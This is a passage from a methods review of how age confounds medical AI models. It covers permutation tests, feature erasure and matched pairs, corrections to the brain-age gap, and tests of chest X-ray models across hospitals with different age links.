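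The example of 200 people shows why. Suppose a model's features reveal exactly who is ill and nothing else. After shuffling within bands, half of the people labelled as patients are really ill, compared with a third of those labelled as controls, because more of the labelled patients are old and illness is more common in the old. A model trained on these labels can use real illness to guess them and reach an AUROC of 0.58, above 0.5, even though ageing itself leaves no trace in the features. The estimate of 0.66 for the walking recordings is therefore probably too low.

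To derive the general result from covariances, let a be the effect of age on a feature, b the effect of the disease on it, and c the correlation between age and disease, with all variables standardised. Age alone contributes ac to the feature's covariance with the diagnosis. After restricted permutation, the average covariance is ac + bc². The extra term, bc², is zero only if the disease has no effect on the feature or is unrelated to age.

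This correction applies to measuring the size of the confounding, not to testing for a sign of disease. Researchers still use restricted permutation to measure confounding, and their measurements need the same caution. Sinha and Raamana (2025), for example, use it in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* because they want to measure the bias before deciding which variables to adjust for.

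As an alternative, the 2019 paper checks which relationships remain after an age correction. Matching should leave age and diagnosis unrelated in the test data. Residualisation should leave score and age unrelated among people with the same diagnosis, which is also the null hypothesis of the partial confounder test. On mPower data, matching passed its check, but residualisation failed because the classifier's score still varied with age.

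### Why encoding age does not prove that a model uses it

To check what a model encodes, researchers often train a probe, a small second model that tries to predict a trait such as age from the first model's internal features. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes age. According to *ShortKit-ML*, which describes a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, probes can often recover sensitive traits.

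However, a model can encode age without using it. Suppose the last layer of a network produces two numbers, one that tracks age and one that tracks a sign of disease. If the final score gives the age number a weight of zero, a probe can still read age perfectly from that layer, but age has no effect on the score.

Experiments support this distinction between encoding age and relying on it. Brown and colleagues at Google trained many networks to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting it. Error rates for detecting effusion changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on data where people with and without effusion had similar ages, but by 47% per decade in networks trained on data with an artificially large age gap between the two groups.

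In Sharma's study, simple probes on PAPILA explained 34% of the variation in age using features from DINOv2, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and 65% using features from RETFound. Yet removing age and sex from the features reduced DINOv2's accuracy more than RETFound's.

### Changing how much age a model encodes

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing (ShorT) to find out whether encoded age affects predictions. They gave each network a second output that predicts age. During training, they could strengthen this output's influence so that the network's features encoded more information about age, or reverse it, as in adversarial training, so that the features encoded less.

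They trained 125 networks, using 25 settings with five random seeds each. For each network, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age and how much the detection and false-alarm rates changed with age. If age encoding drives the unequal performance, networks that encode age more strongly should perform more unequally. The null hypothesis is that the two are uncorrelated across networks.

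Because encoding is measured by the probe's error, a negative correlation indicates a shortcut:

| Training data | Average age gap | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger age gap | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years (acne patients younger) | −0.177 | 0.075 |

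In the effusion experiments, widening the age gap strengthened the correlation and removing the gap eliminated it, as expected if the method works. The acne networks came from a different project that classified photographs of skin conditions. These networks encoded age strongly and were much worse at detecting acne in older people, but Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that there were too few older patients for the networks to learn from.

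The correlations for acne and the original effusion data are similar (−0.177 and −0.224), even though only one is significant. The acne networks could therefore still be using age as a modest shortcut.

ShorT also requires retraining dozens of networks, which an outside reviewer usually cannot do. It tests whether age encoding affects performance across age groups, but does not measure how much of the AUROC comes from age.

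### Erasing age and sex from the features

Erasure tests whether a score relies on age and doesn't require retraining the network. Sharma applied it to six foundation models, three for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier predicts the disease from that list.

To find the age direction, Sharma subtracted the average features of people under 60 from those of people aged 60 or over. The sex direction is the difference between the averages for the two sexes. If d is one of these directions, scaled to length 1, erasure replaces a person's features x with

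x − (x · d)d.

For example, suppose an image has only two features, x = (5, 0), and the age direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). The image's position along the age direction is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3d from x leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose position along the age direction is zero.

Sharma then retrained the simple classifier on the remaining features. On PAPILA, the AUROC fell by 0.032 to 0.090, depending on the model. Removing any two directions might reduce accuracy somewhat, so Sharma also repeated the erasure 100 times after randomly reassigning ages and sexes among patients. Erasing the real traits reduced accuracy more than erasing the shuffled ones in all 12 combinations of model and disease in the main analysis.

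This loss has two possible explanations. The classifier may use age as a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as ill because patients in the dataset are older. Alternatively, glaucoma may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, which Sharma calls an overlap, so that erasing age also erases signs of disease.

### Repeating the erasure on matched pairs

The two explanations predict different results when patients and controls are the same age. Age then no longer predicts the diagnosis, so erasing a shortcut based on age should not reduce the AUROC. Erasing signs of disease that overlap with ageing should still reduce it, because those signs would still help distinguish patients from controls.

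Sharma paired each diseased eye with a healthy eye from someone no more than two years older or younger, retrained the classifier on these pairs and erased age and sex again. Sharma repeated this for 20 random matchings and, from each result, subtracted the average drop in performance caused by erasing shuffled traits. PAPILA provided 79 pairs.

| Model | Change in AUROC, all eyes | Change in AUROC, matched pairs | AUROC on matched pairs before erasure |
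|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | −0.057 | +0.010 | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| DINOv2 | −0.090 | −0.003 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.012 | 0.72 to 0.77 |

After matching, the loss almost disappeared, which suggests an age shortcut. But all three models still distinguished diseased from healthy eyes far better than chance, while age and sex alone had an AUROC of only 0.44. The models could therefore use the same features both as a shortcut and to detect glaucoma. Readers need both results, because the loss from erasure alone might lead them to dismiss the models, and the matched AUROC alone might hide the shortcut.

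For 79 pairs and an AUROC of 0.75, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.04. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because some people contributed both eyes. The matched models are still clearly better than chance, but the evidence against an overlap is weaker. When Sharma used features from an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% interval for the matched change ran from −0.033 to +0.029, so an overlap worth 0.03 would have been hard to detect.

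Matching on age alone can also mislead. For enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, a loss of 0.002 to 0.008 remained in nearly every age-matched set, which looked like an overlap. The loss disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. Sex still predicted the diagnosis in the age-matched pairs, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. The same happened with RETFound on glaucoma in ODIR-5K. PAPILA had too few pairs to match on both age and sex.

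The cataract results show that a disease can be strongly related to age without the model depending much on age. In ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predicted cataract with an AUROC of 0.725. The models scored about 0.97 on all eyes and 0.955 to 0.961 on 307 age-matched pairs. Sharma describes cataract as a disease without a shortcut, but erasure lowered the score by about 0.01 on all eyes and not at all on matched ones, which by the test's logic indicates a very small shortcut.

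### Planted signals and the limits of the test

A result of no overlap is useful only if the test can detect overlap when it exists. Sharma therefore altered real data so that the correct answer was known.

In one experiment, Sharma widened the age gap between ODIR-5K patients and controls from 5.3 to 9.3 years by choosing younger controls. For RETFound, the drop in performance from erasing age information grew from 0.030 to 0.058 across the whole sample but barely changed in age-matched pairs. This is the correct result, because the extra age gap had nothing to do with the disease.

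In another experiment, Sharma made disease overlap with age by shifting the features of diseased people along the age direction, so that they looked older to the model whatever their real age. A shift of half a standard deviation increased RETFound's performance loss from erasing age to 0.125 across everyone. In matched pairs, erasing age lowered performance by only 0.007 more than erasing shuffled traits did, because the classifier could recover most of the erased signal from other correlated features. With the same shift, the matched-pair loss for a chest X-ray model was 0.024.

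Sharma also planted labels that depended on age but had no overlap. The test gave no false alarms in six attempts with RETFound, but it wrongly indicated an overlap in three of six with DINOv2, showing false drops in performance of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest drop the test can resolve. After matching on both age and sex, no remaining drop exceeded 0.001.

These checks make the evidence for shortcuts more convincing than the evidence against overlaps. In the retinal data, a substantial shift of half a standard deviation produced a matched cost only slightly above the resolution of 0.005. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation produced a matched cost of 0.004, which is below the resolution. The resolution also comes from larger datasets than PAPILA, so it does not measure the precision of the PAPILA result.

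Erasure is also a poor way to make a model ignore age. After erasure, linear probes could no longer predict whether someone was 60 or older, but a small neural network still could. For RETFound on ODIR-5K, the small network's AUROC was 0.722 before erasure and 0.715 afterwards. If a developer trains another network on the erased features, its predictions may therefore depend on age again.

### When features identify the person

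Age is one of many stable traits that distinguish people. In June 2026, Lin and colleagues published FMScope, a set of checks that measure how strongly EEG foundation models encode a person's identity. They applied it to REVE, LaBraM and CBraMod on four datasets.

One study divided the variation in each model's features into parts associated with the person's identity and with the label. Identity accounted for 13 to 89 times as much variation as it would in random numbers. In a dataset of 65 people with and without Alzheimer's disease, identity accounted for 46% to 59% of the variation and diagnosis for 5% to 7%. A simple classifier using features from REVE, one of the models, identified the right person among the 65 in 99% of five-second windows. Further training on the diagnosis or other label increased the share associated with identity for every model on every dataset.

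One dataset on chronic stress contains 70 recordings from 17 students, 14 of whom had the same label in every recording. An earlier evaluation reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90, but recordings from the same people appeared in both the training and test data. That figure was also the best of four random splits, the worst of which gave 0.67. When Lin and colleagues kept each person's recordings together in splitting the data, the three foundation models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing, so the earlier result was probably due to data leakage.

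FMScope does not measure how much of the identity share is due to age. A large identity share shows that the features encode identity, but the classifier may not use it.

Lin and colleagues therefore erased identity with LEACE, a method that prevents any linear classifier from recovering it. In a dataset with recordings of each of 36 people both at rest and while doing mental arithmetic, erasure raised balanced accuracy at distinguishing the two conditions by 6 to 12 percentage points, because differences between people had been obscuring the difference between conditions.

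The same experiment cannot be interpreted for dementia. Each person either has the diagnosis or does not, so any difference between the average patient and the average control is also a difference between people. Erasing identity removes that difference whether it comes from the disease, age or chance. Researchers can match patients and controls by age but not by identity. Lin and colleagues conclude that recording the same people more often would not solve this problem, and that developers need to link the features to an independently established physiological sign of the disease.

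## Biomarkers calculated from age, such as the brain-age gap

Residualisation subtracts the effect of age from a model's inputs. For some biomarkers, developers instead subtract age from the model's output. To calculate the brain-age gap, for example, they train a model to predict age from a brain scan or an EEG, then subtract the person's true age from the prediction. A 60-year-old with a predicted age of 70 has a gap of +10 years, which researchers usually interpret as a sign that the brain has aged faster than normal.

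Sihag, Mateos and Ribeiro (2025), in *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect brain data from healthy people of known age.
2. Train a regression model to predict their ages.
3. Measure how the model's errors depend on age in healthy people, and correct for it.
4. Apply the model and the correction to new people, and subtract their true ages.

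Training requires no diagnoses, so researchers can use the same model to study Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia or head injury. But the formula for the gap includes the person's age, so without the third step, the gap tends to be lower in older people. A learned biomarker that predicts a diagnosis may instead turn out to be a noisy estimate of age.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose the healthy people in the training data average 60 years, and the model's predictions follow the line

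predicted age = 60 + 0.6 × (age − 60).

A control aged 65 gets a predicted age of 63, a gap of −2. A healthy 75-year-old gets 69, a gap of −6. If a 75-year-old patient has a disease that adds four years to the predicted age, the prediction is 73 and the gap is −2, the same as the 65-year-old control's. Comparing those two gaps would not show the disease's effect on the scan.

The slope of predicted age against true age is below 1 because a scan does not determine age exactly. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error therefore lies between the age estimated from the scan alone and the average age in the training data. For a model with the smallest possible expected squared error, the slope equals r², where r is the correlation between predicted and true age. A correlation of 0.77 gives a slope of about 0.6, and a correlation of 0.9 gives a slope of 0.81.

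For the same model, true age accounts for a share 1 − r² of the variation in healthy people's gaps, which is 40% in the example. This share grows as the model gets worse. A model that had learned nothing would predict 60 for everyone, so its gap would be 60 minus the person's age. In the earlier worked example, where patients average 72 years and controls 64, the patient would have the higher gap in only 24% of patient–control pairs. If patients were instead eight years younger than controls on average, their gaps would average eight years higher, which would look like accelerated ageing even though the model had learned nothing.

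### Correcting the gap

To correct the gap, researchers fit a line to healthy people's gaps,

predicted age − age = ω × age + ϱ,

and subtract the line's value from each new person's gap. In the example, ω is −0.4 and ϱ is 24. The line gives −2 at age 65 and −6 at age 75, so the control's corrected gap is 0 and the patient's is +4.

Some researchers invert the fitted line instead of subtracting it. Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, fit predicted age as a × age + b and calculate the gap as (predicted age − b)/a − age. In the example, a is 0.6 and b is 24, so the same patient has a gap of (73 − 24)/0.6 − 75 = 6.7 years. Both figures are defensible, because the model's prediction rises by only 0.6 years for each year of ageing, so a disease that makes the brain look 6.7 years older adds four years to the prediction. Dividing every gap by the same number doesn't affect the AUROC,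 but readers can't compare gaps in years between papers that use different corrections.

Researchers should fit the correction line to healthy people whose data were not used to train the model. A flexible network may predict its training participants' ages almost perfectly, so their gaps would all be close to zero and a line fitted to them would do nothing to correct the gaps of new people.

Mistakes in correcting for patients' ages can erase an effect or create one. If researchers fit a separate line to the patients, the patients' average gap becomes zero regardless of the disease's effect. If they fit one line to patients and controls together, the correction removes part of that effect, as in residualisation. In the worked example, with groups of equal size, a true effect of four years would shrink to 3.2 years.

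The correction can just as easily create an apparent effect of disease. Many papers add the corrected gap to the person's true age and call the sum the corrected brain age. In the example, this sum equals the model's prediction plus 0.4 × age − 24. For the model that had learned nothing, it equals the person's true age. That model would appear to predict age without error, and its corrected brain age would distinguish patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.76. Developers should therefore report accuracy before correction and use the corrected gap, not the corrected brain age, to look for an effect of disease.

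### Comparing the gap with age

Researchers can see what a brain-age model contributes by testing age, predicted age, the gap, and age combined with the gap on the same people. The table shows this comparison for the worked example, with a random error of five years in each prediction. In one column the disease has no effect on the scan, and in the other it adds four years to the predicted age.

| Score | AUROC, no disease effect | AUROC, four-year effect |
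|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Predicted age | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Gap, uncorrected | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Gap, corrected | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Age and gap | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Predicted age has an AUROC of 0.69 even when the scan contains no sign of the disease, because it is still a noisy copy of age. The uncorrected gap looks almost useless when the disease does affect the scan, and makes patients' brains look unusually young when it doesn't. The corrected gap is not misleading in either column. Its AUROC of 0.71 is lower than that of age, but it stays the same among people of the same age.

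Predicted age, the raw gap and the linearly corrected gap differ only by a multiple of age and a constant. If a regression already includes age, adding any one of the three therefore gives the same fit and the same p-value for what it adds beyond age. Including age also protects the result from a bad linear correction. If the correction was nonlinear, the regression needs a nonlinear age term too.

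### How much the gap explains beyond age

When the outcome is a measurement, such as a cognitive test score, commonality analysis divides the variation that age and brain age explain into three parts. Researchers fit one regression on age, one on brain age and one on both, and record the share of variation each explains (R²).

- Unique to brain age: R² of both − R² of age
- Unique to age: R² of both − R² of brain age
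- Common to the two: R² of age + R² of brain age − R² of both

If age explains 30% of the variation in test scores, brain age explains 25%, and the two together explain 32%, then 2% is unique to brain age, 7% is unique to age and 23% is common to both. A paper that reported only the 25% would greatly overstate how much information the scan adds to age.

Tetereva and Pat (2024) applied this method in *Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition in older individuals*. They built 26 brain-age models from the MRI scans of 504 people aged 36 to 100 and tested how well brain age explained fluid cognition, also called fluid intelligence. Brain age added only about 1.6 percentage points to what true age explained. In the models that predicted age best, brain age and true age together explained about 32% of the variation in fluid cognition, and about 29 of those 32 points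 were common to both. Models trained to predict cognition directly from the scans explained about 11 points more, so the scans contained information about cognition that the brain-age models left out.

The variation that age and brain age both explain may well reflect a real biological process. If people's thinking slows because their brains shrink with age, then both will explain much of the same variation in thinking speed. But a doctor who knows the patient's age already has that information.

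*Federated Learning for MRI-based BrainAGE* (Roca, Tommasi and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small gain in 1,023 stroke patients. A regression on age, sex, medical history, stroke severity and treatment predicted which patients would be living independently three months later with an AUROC of 0.770. Adding the brain-age gap, calculated from scans taken before treatment, raised the AUROC to between 0.772 and 0.778, depending on which of 12 brain-age models was used. The gap's coefficient was still significant in all 12 regressions, and each additional year of gap lowered the odds of living independently by 2% to 4.5%.

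So the gap adds information, but too little to change the ranking much. Roca and colleagues trained their models on stroke patients instead of healthy people, so a positive gap means that a patient's brain looks older than is typical for stroke patients of the same age.

### The gap in EEG recordings

In an early test on clinical EEGs, the brain-age gap did not identify abnormal recordings significantly better than chance, but a simple cut-off on age did. In *Brain Age Revisited*, Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict age from recordings that doctors at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia had labelled normal. Its average error on new people with normal EEGs was 6.6 years, the best result for EEG at the time. The researchers corrected the gap with a curve, then classified a recording as abnormal if its gap was unusually high or low. The balanced accuracy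 of this method was 53.4%.

The brains of people with abnormal EEGs also looked younger for their age than those of people with normal EEGs, by four years on average. Gemein and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that illness makes the brain look older. They suggest that the gap is mostly a stable personal trait, set by genes and early life. In support, they found no significant change in the gap among 133 people whose EEGs went from normal to abnormal, or among 136 whose EEGs went from abnormal to normal.

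Regression to the mean may explain the younger-looking brains. The network's average error was 12.9 years on abnormal recordings, almost twice its error on normal ones, so illness seems to have made age harder to predict. If the slope in the earlier example fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in patients, a 75-year-old patient would get a predicted age of 64.5. The gap would be −10.5 years, and a correction fitted to healthy people would remove only 6 of those years, leaving −4.5. The patient's brain would look young only because the predictions followed age less closely in patients. The correction works only if predicted age rises as steeply with actual age in patients as in healthy people, which researchers can check by plotting patients' corrected gaps against their ages.

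The two groups were also hard to tell apart by brain age. The people with normal EEGs were hospital patients, so many were probably ill. Many conditions that make an EEG abnormal, such as epilepsy, need not resemble ageing.

Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *NeuroAtlas*, published in May. They compared 26 models, including about ten EEG foundation models, on sleep recordings from the PhysioNet contest. They trained a simple regression on each model's features to predict the ages of healthy people, then calculated the gaps of 100 people with cognitive impairment and 100 healthy people of similar age.

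| Model | Average error in age | Correlation with age | Difference in mean gap | AUROC of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' brain-age model | 4.86 years | 0.79 | +1.99 years | 0.592 |
| NeuroLM, a foundation model | 7.22 years | 0.40 | +1.72 years | 0.592 |

These two models had the highest AUROCs, and most of the others were close to chance. With 100 people in each group, an AUROC of 0.592 has a standard error of about 0.04. The best of 26 independent models with no predictive value would score about 0.58 on average, so the result is weak evidence of any effect.

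The test may still understate how well the gap can predict the diagnosis. Kontras and colleagues used the raw difference between predicted and true age, so age differences within each group added noise even after matching. By the 1 − r² rule, true age would account for about 84% of the variation in NeuroLM's gaps and 38% in the other model's. Correcting the gaps for age might therefore have raised both AUROCs, and NeuroLM's by more. The regressions were also trained on only about 170 healthy people. However, models trained directly on the diagnosis reached only about 0.60 on the contest data, so there is no clear sign that the gap missed a strong signal.

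Brain-age models also transferred poorly between datasets. Kontras and colleagues trained regressions on several sleep studies together and tested them on another. Only 3 of 42 predicted age better than assigning everyone the new study's average age. A clinic that adopts a brain-age model would need to test its own healthy volunteers to find out what gap is normal on its equipment.

### Disease effects in people of similar age

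The evidence for the brain-age gap is stronger in MRI. Sihag and colleagues trained a model on the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 611 healthy people. They then applied it to people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls from a separate study. The corrected gap averaged 4.7 years in the patients and zero in the controls. If the gaps were normally distributed, the means and standard deviations imply an AUROC of about 0.83. Age could not have produced this result, because both groups averaged about 74 years old. Among the 70 patients with a severity score, those with more severe dementia tended to have larger gaps (correlation 0.35).

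The effect was much smaller in people with mild cognitive impairment, for whom an early test would be most useful. Their gap averaged 1.2 years, which implies an AUROC of about 0.61. Patients with Alzheimer's have a visibly thinner cortex than controls of the same age, so developers should check whether the gap identifies patients better than average cortical thickness corrected for age.

Snel and Schulz matched each patient in the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British adults, with a control of the same age and sex. They calculated one age gap from brain scans and another from 251 measurements of molecules in the blood. They reported how many standard deviations separated the mean gaps of patients and controls. The table gives the equivalent AUROC, assuming normal distributions.

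| Disease | Source of the gap | AUROC | AUROC after removing 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | Brain scan | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | Brain scan | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Blood | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Chronic kidney disease | Blood | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The last column comes from an attempt to find undiagnosed illness in the "healthy" training group. If some of these people have early diabetes, the model learns that high blood sugar is normal for their age, and the gap becomes less sensitive to diabetes. Snel and Schulz calculated how much each training participant reduced the difference between patients and controls, then removed the 10% who reduced it most. Removing people at random had no effect. In the diabetes analysis, the removed people had somewhat higher long-term blood sugar than others of their age and sex, although the model was not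 given that measurement.

Snel and Schulz used the diagnoses of half the patients and controls to choose whom to remove, and tested the result on the other half. This is a fair test, but the improved gap is now tuned to a particular disease, such as diabetes. The natural comparison is therefore with a model trained to detect that disease directly.

In repeated scans of the same people, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning*, found that the brain-age gap grew in people with Alzheimer's disease and in people whose mild impairment later progressed. It stayed stable in healthy people and in those whose impairment did not progress. Regression to the mean cannot explain the growth, because it would make an uncorrected gap fall as a person ages. The finding is also evidence against the view that the gap is only a fixed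 trait, at least for MRI and Alzheimer's disease.

None of this shows that the gap measures a disease process, because a diagnosis is not a direct measurement of one. *A Cautionary Tale of Self-Supervised Learning for Imaging Biomarkers* (Reynolds, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared three gaps, calculated from different kinds of features in each person's last MRI scan, with what pathologists found in the brain after death. All three gaps were associated with the changes of Alzheimer's disease and with Lewy body disease, in which clumps of protein form in nerve cells. None was associated with deposits of the protein TDP-43. Few learned biomarkers have this kind of evidence, which bears on the strongest claim for a biomarker, that it measures a disease process.

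### Does a more accurate age model give a better gap?

Developers usually judge a brain-age model by how accurately it predicts healthy people's ages. But a model that predicted everyone's age perfectly, including patients', would give everyone a gap of zero, so the gap couldn't distinguish patients from healthy people. Researchers disagree about whether improving accuracy short of that point helps or hurts detection.

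Estimating age more accurately can make the gap worse at detecting disease if the most reliable signs of age are ones that disease doesn't affect. Suppose a scan provides two estimates of age with independent errors. One has a typical error of 2 years and is unaffected by disease. The other has a typical error of 6 years and is 5 years too high in patients. The most accurate combination weights the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.1. Its typical error is 1.9 years, but disease raises the combined estimate by only half a year, so the gap between estimated and actual age has an AUROC of 0.57 among people of the same age. The second estimate alone has an AUROC of 0.72, although its typical error is about three times as large.

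Predicting age more accurately improves diagnosis when the accuracy comes from reducing random error. In the earlier example, halving the random error from 5 years to 2.5 while keeping the four-year effect would raise the corrected gap's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.87. The average error in healthy people does not show whether a gain in accuracy came from less random error.

In published results, a model that predicts age more accurately does not always have a more useful gap. In NeuroAtlas, two models with very different errors had gaps with the same AUROC. Roca and colleagues' most accurate model had an average error of 5.5 years and raised the AUROC for recovery from stroke to 0.775, while a version trained at a single hospital had an error of 7.0 years and raised it to 0.778. They conclude that accuracy is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for clinical relevance. When Snel and Schulz removed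 the harmful 10% of training participants, the gap became better at detecting multiple sclerosis, but the error in healthy people's predicted age did not change.

In Reynolds and colleagues' study, the brain-age gap from the most accurate model, with an average error of 4.05 years, was associated with amyloid deposits in the brain's blood vessels. So was the gap from the least accurate model, with an error of 4.65 years, but the gap from a model with an error of 4.56 years was not. These results don't show that greater accuracy is harmful.

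Barbano and colleagues argue that whether better age prediction improves diagnosis depends on how developers train the model. They took networks that had learned to predict age and trained them further to recognise Alzheimer's disease. Among networks first trained in the standard way, those that predicted age better were hardly any better at diagnosis, with a correlation of 0.10. Among networks trained by their contrastive method, which teaches a network to represent people of similar age similarly, the correlation was 0.99. But this experiment tested how useful the networks' features were for learning a diagnosis, rather than testing the brain-age gap itself. When they used the gap alone to detect Alzheimer's in the larger of two datasets, the contrastive method had an AUROC of 0.82 and the standard one 0.81.

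Developers who want a useful brain-age gap therefore have to choose between models by testing them on patients and controls of similar age, then confirm the choice on different people. Both steps require diagnoses, which the brain-age approach had seemed to make unnecessary.

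## Testing at hospitals where age and disease are linked differently

Developers usually confirm a result on new people by running the finished model at another hospital. A model that only copies age can have a similar AUROC there, because patients at the second hospital are probably older than controls too. Developers may then wrongly conclude that the model detects the disease. In the earlier worked example, where patients are on average eight years older than controls, the noisy copy of age has an AUROC of 0.71. It would have the same AUROC at any hospital where patients and controls had the same age distributions as in the example, as long as it estimated age equally well there.

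Testing at more hospitals cannot show whether a model detects a disease or a stand-in for it if the stand-in matches the diagnosis at every hospital, as Oh and Jin (2026) explain in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model of either kind would make the same predictions. Their example of a stand-in is the way staff position patients for a chest X-ray. Testing both models on someone who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would show which model is which. If no hospital has such a patient, researchers have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

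Age is an easier problem because some young people have the disease and some old people are healthy. These groups are outnumbered, so they have little influence on the AUROC. A more informative test sample has a larger share of both groups, which weakens, removes or reverses the link between age and diagnosis.

### What a changed link does to the AUROC

The table shows four scores from the earlier examples applied to three hospitals without retraining. The standard deviation of age is 8 years in every group.

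| Score | Patients 8 years older | Same average age | Patients 8 years younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Noisy copy of age | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Disease sign unrelated to age | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Age combined with that sign | 0.785 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

When both groups have the same average age, the noisy copy does no better than chance. When patients are the younger group, it ranks the patient higher in only 29% of pairs, because it still gives older people higher scores. A score of 0.29 is stronger evidence of reliance on age than a score of 0.50, which could also mean that the model doesn't work with the new hospital's equipment.

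The score in the last row contains a real sign of disease, and at all three hospitals it would rank a patient above a control of the same age 64% of the time. Its AUROC still falls to 0.32 because training gave age so much weight. A reversed test can therefore show that a model relies on age, but it can't show that the model detects nothing else. It also doesn't predict how the score would perform in an ordinary clinic, where patients are older than controls.

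### Choosing a site or resampling

One way to change the link between age and disease is to test the model at a hospital where the age gap between people with and without the disease is different. A clinic for early-onset dementia might be suitable if the people it examines and finds free of dementia are about as old as those it diagnoses. Developers should calculate the AUROC of age there before running the model. If it is 0.76 again, the test cannot show whether the model detects disease or only estimates age.

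The other way is to resample an existing test set. Suppose it contains 80 patients and 120 controls, divided into an older and a younger group:

| Sample | Older patients | Younger patients | Older controls | Younger controls | AUROC of age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Link removed | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Link reversed | 5 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |

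Resampling keeps the equipment, staff and diagnostic rules the same, so a fall in AUROC has fewer possible causes than it would at a new hospital. Like matching, it discards people, leaving only 25 patients in the reversed sample. In that sample, the AUROC of a useless score would have a standard error of about 0.07.

Most of those 25 patients are also young, and the disease may be milder or harder to see in them. Developers can check for this by testing the model on only the younger patients and younger controls. If it still works well there, its failure in the reversed sample probably comes from ranking people of different ages.

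### Chest X-rays

An early experiment changed the link between age and disease from training to testing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital, along with two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They first showed that networks could predict personal traits from an X-ray. The AUROC for sex was 0.96 at the hospital and 1.00 in both public collections. The AUROC for being over about 60 was 0.72 at the hospital, 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert.

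They then built training sets in which a trait matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one, everyone with heart failure was 63 or older and everyone else was younger. In the test sets, the trait and the diagnosis were unrelated. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a set of similar size without the link. These are the results for sex:

| Data | Diagnosis | AUROC, trained without the link | AUROC, trained with the link |
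|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Linking age to the diagnosis also lowered the AUROC significantly in both public collections. At the hospital, the drop was not significant (p = 0.20), but the test set had only 111 patients, and networks predicted age less accurately from those X-rays.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested how well each network's score identified the trait, not just the diagnosis, and found that the networks had mostly learned the trait. A network trained on data that tied heart failure to age detected heart failure with an AUROC of 0.66, but the same score identified older patients with an AUROC of 0.81. With sex as the trait, the AUROCs were 0.59 for heart failure and 0.92 for sex.

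The team reduced the problem by training networks first on the public X-rays and then to detect pneumonia in the hospital's patients, using data in which pneumonia was not linked to the trait. They then trained only the last layer to detect heart failure. With age as the trait, this raised the AUROC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84, though the score still identified older patients with an AUROC of 0.73.

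A perfect match between trait and diagnosis is rare outside an experiment, so these drops are larger than most real models would suffer.

Müller and Berens used a slightly weaker link and added a test set in which the link was reversed. In their training data, 95% of the X-rays showed either a man with fluid around the lungs or a woman without it. The network's AUROC was 0.79 on both the standard test set and a set balanced by sex, but 0.46 on the reversed set. The standard test did not reveal the problem because sex and fluid are almost unrelated in CheXpert, the source of the images.

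When Müller and Berens showed the network the rare combinations more often during training, it scored 0.88 on the standard and balanced sets and 0.84 on the reversed one. Learning the shortcut had therefore lowered the first network's accuracy even on the balanced set, where sex predicted nothing, but its score of 0.79 there could not have revealed this without the comparison.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used existing differences between hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, and tested them on five others from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On the Boston data, the rate at which networks missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Networks that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with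 a correlation of 0.81 for enlarged hearts. This correlation is consistent with the networks using age as a shortcut, but does not prove that they did.

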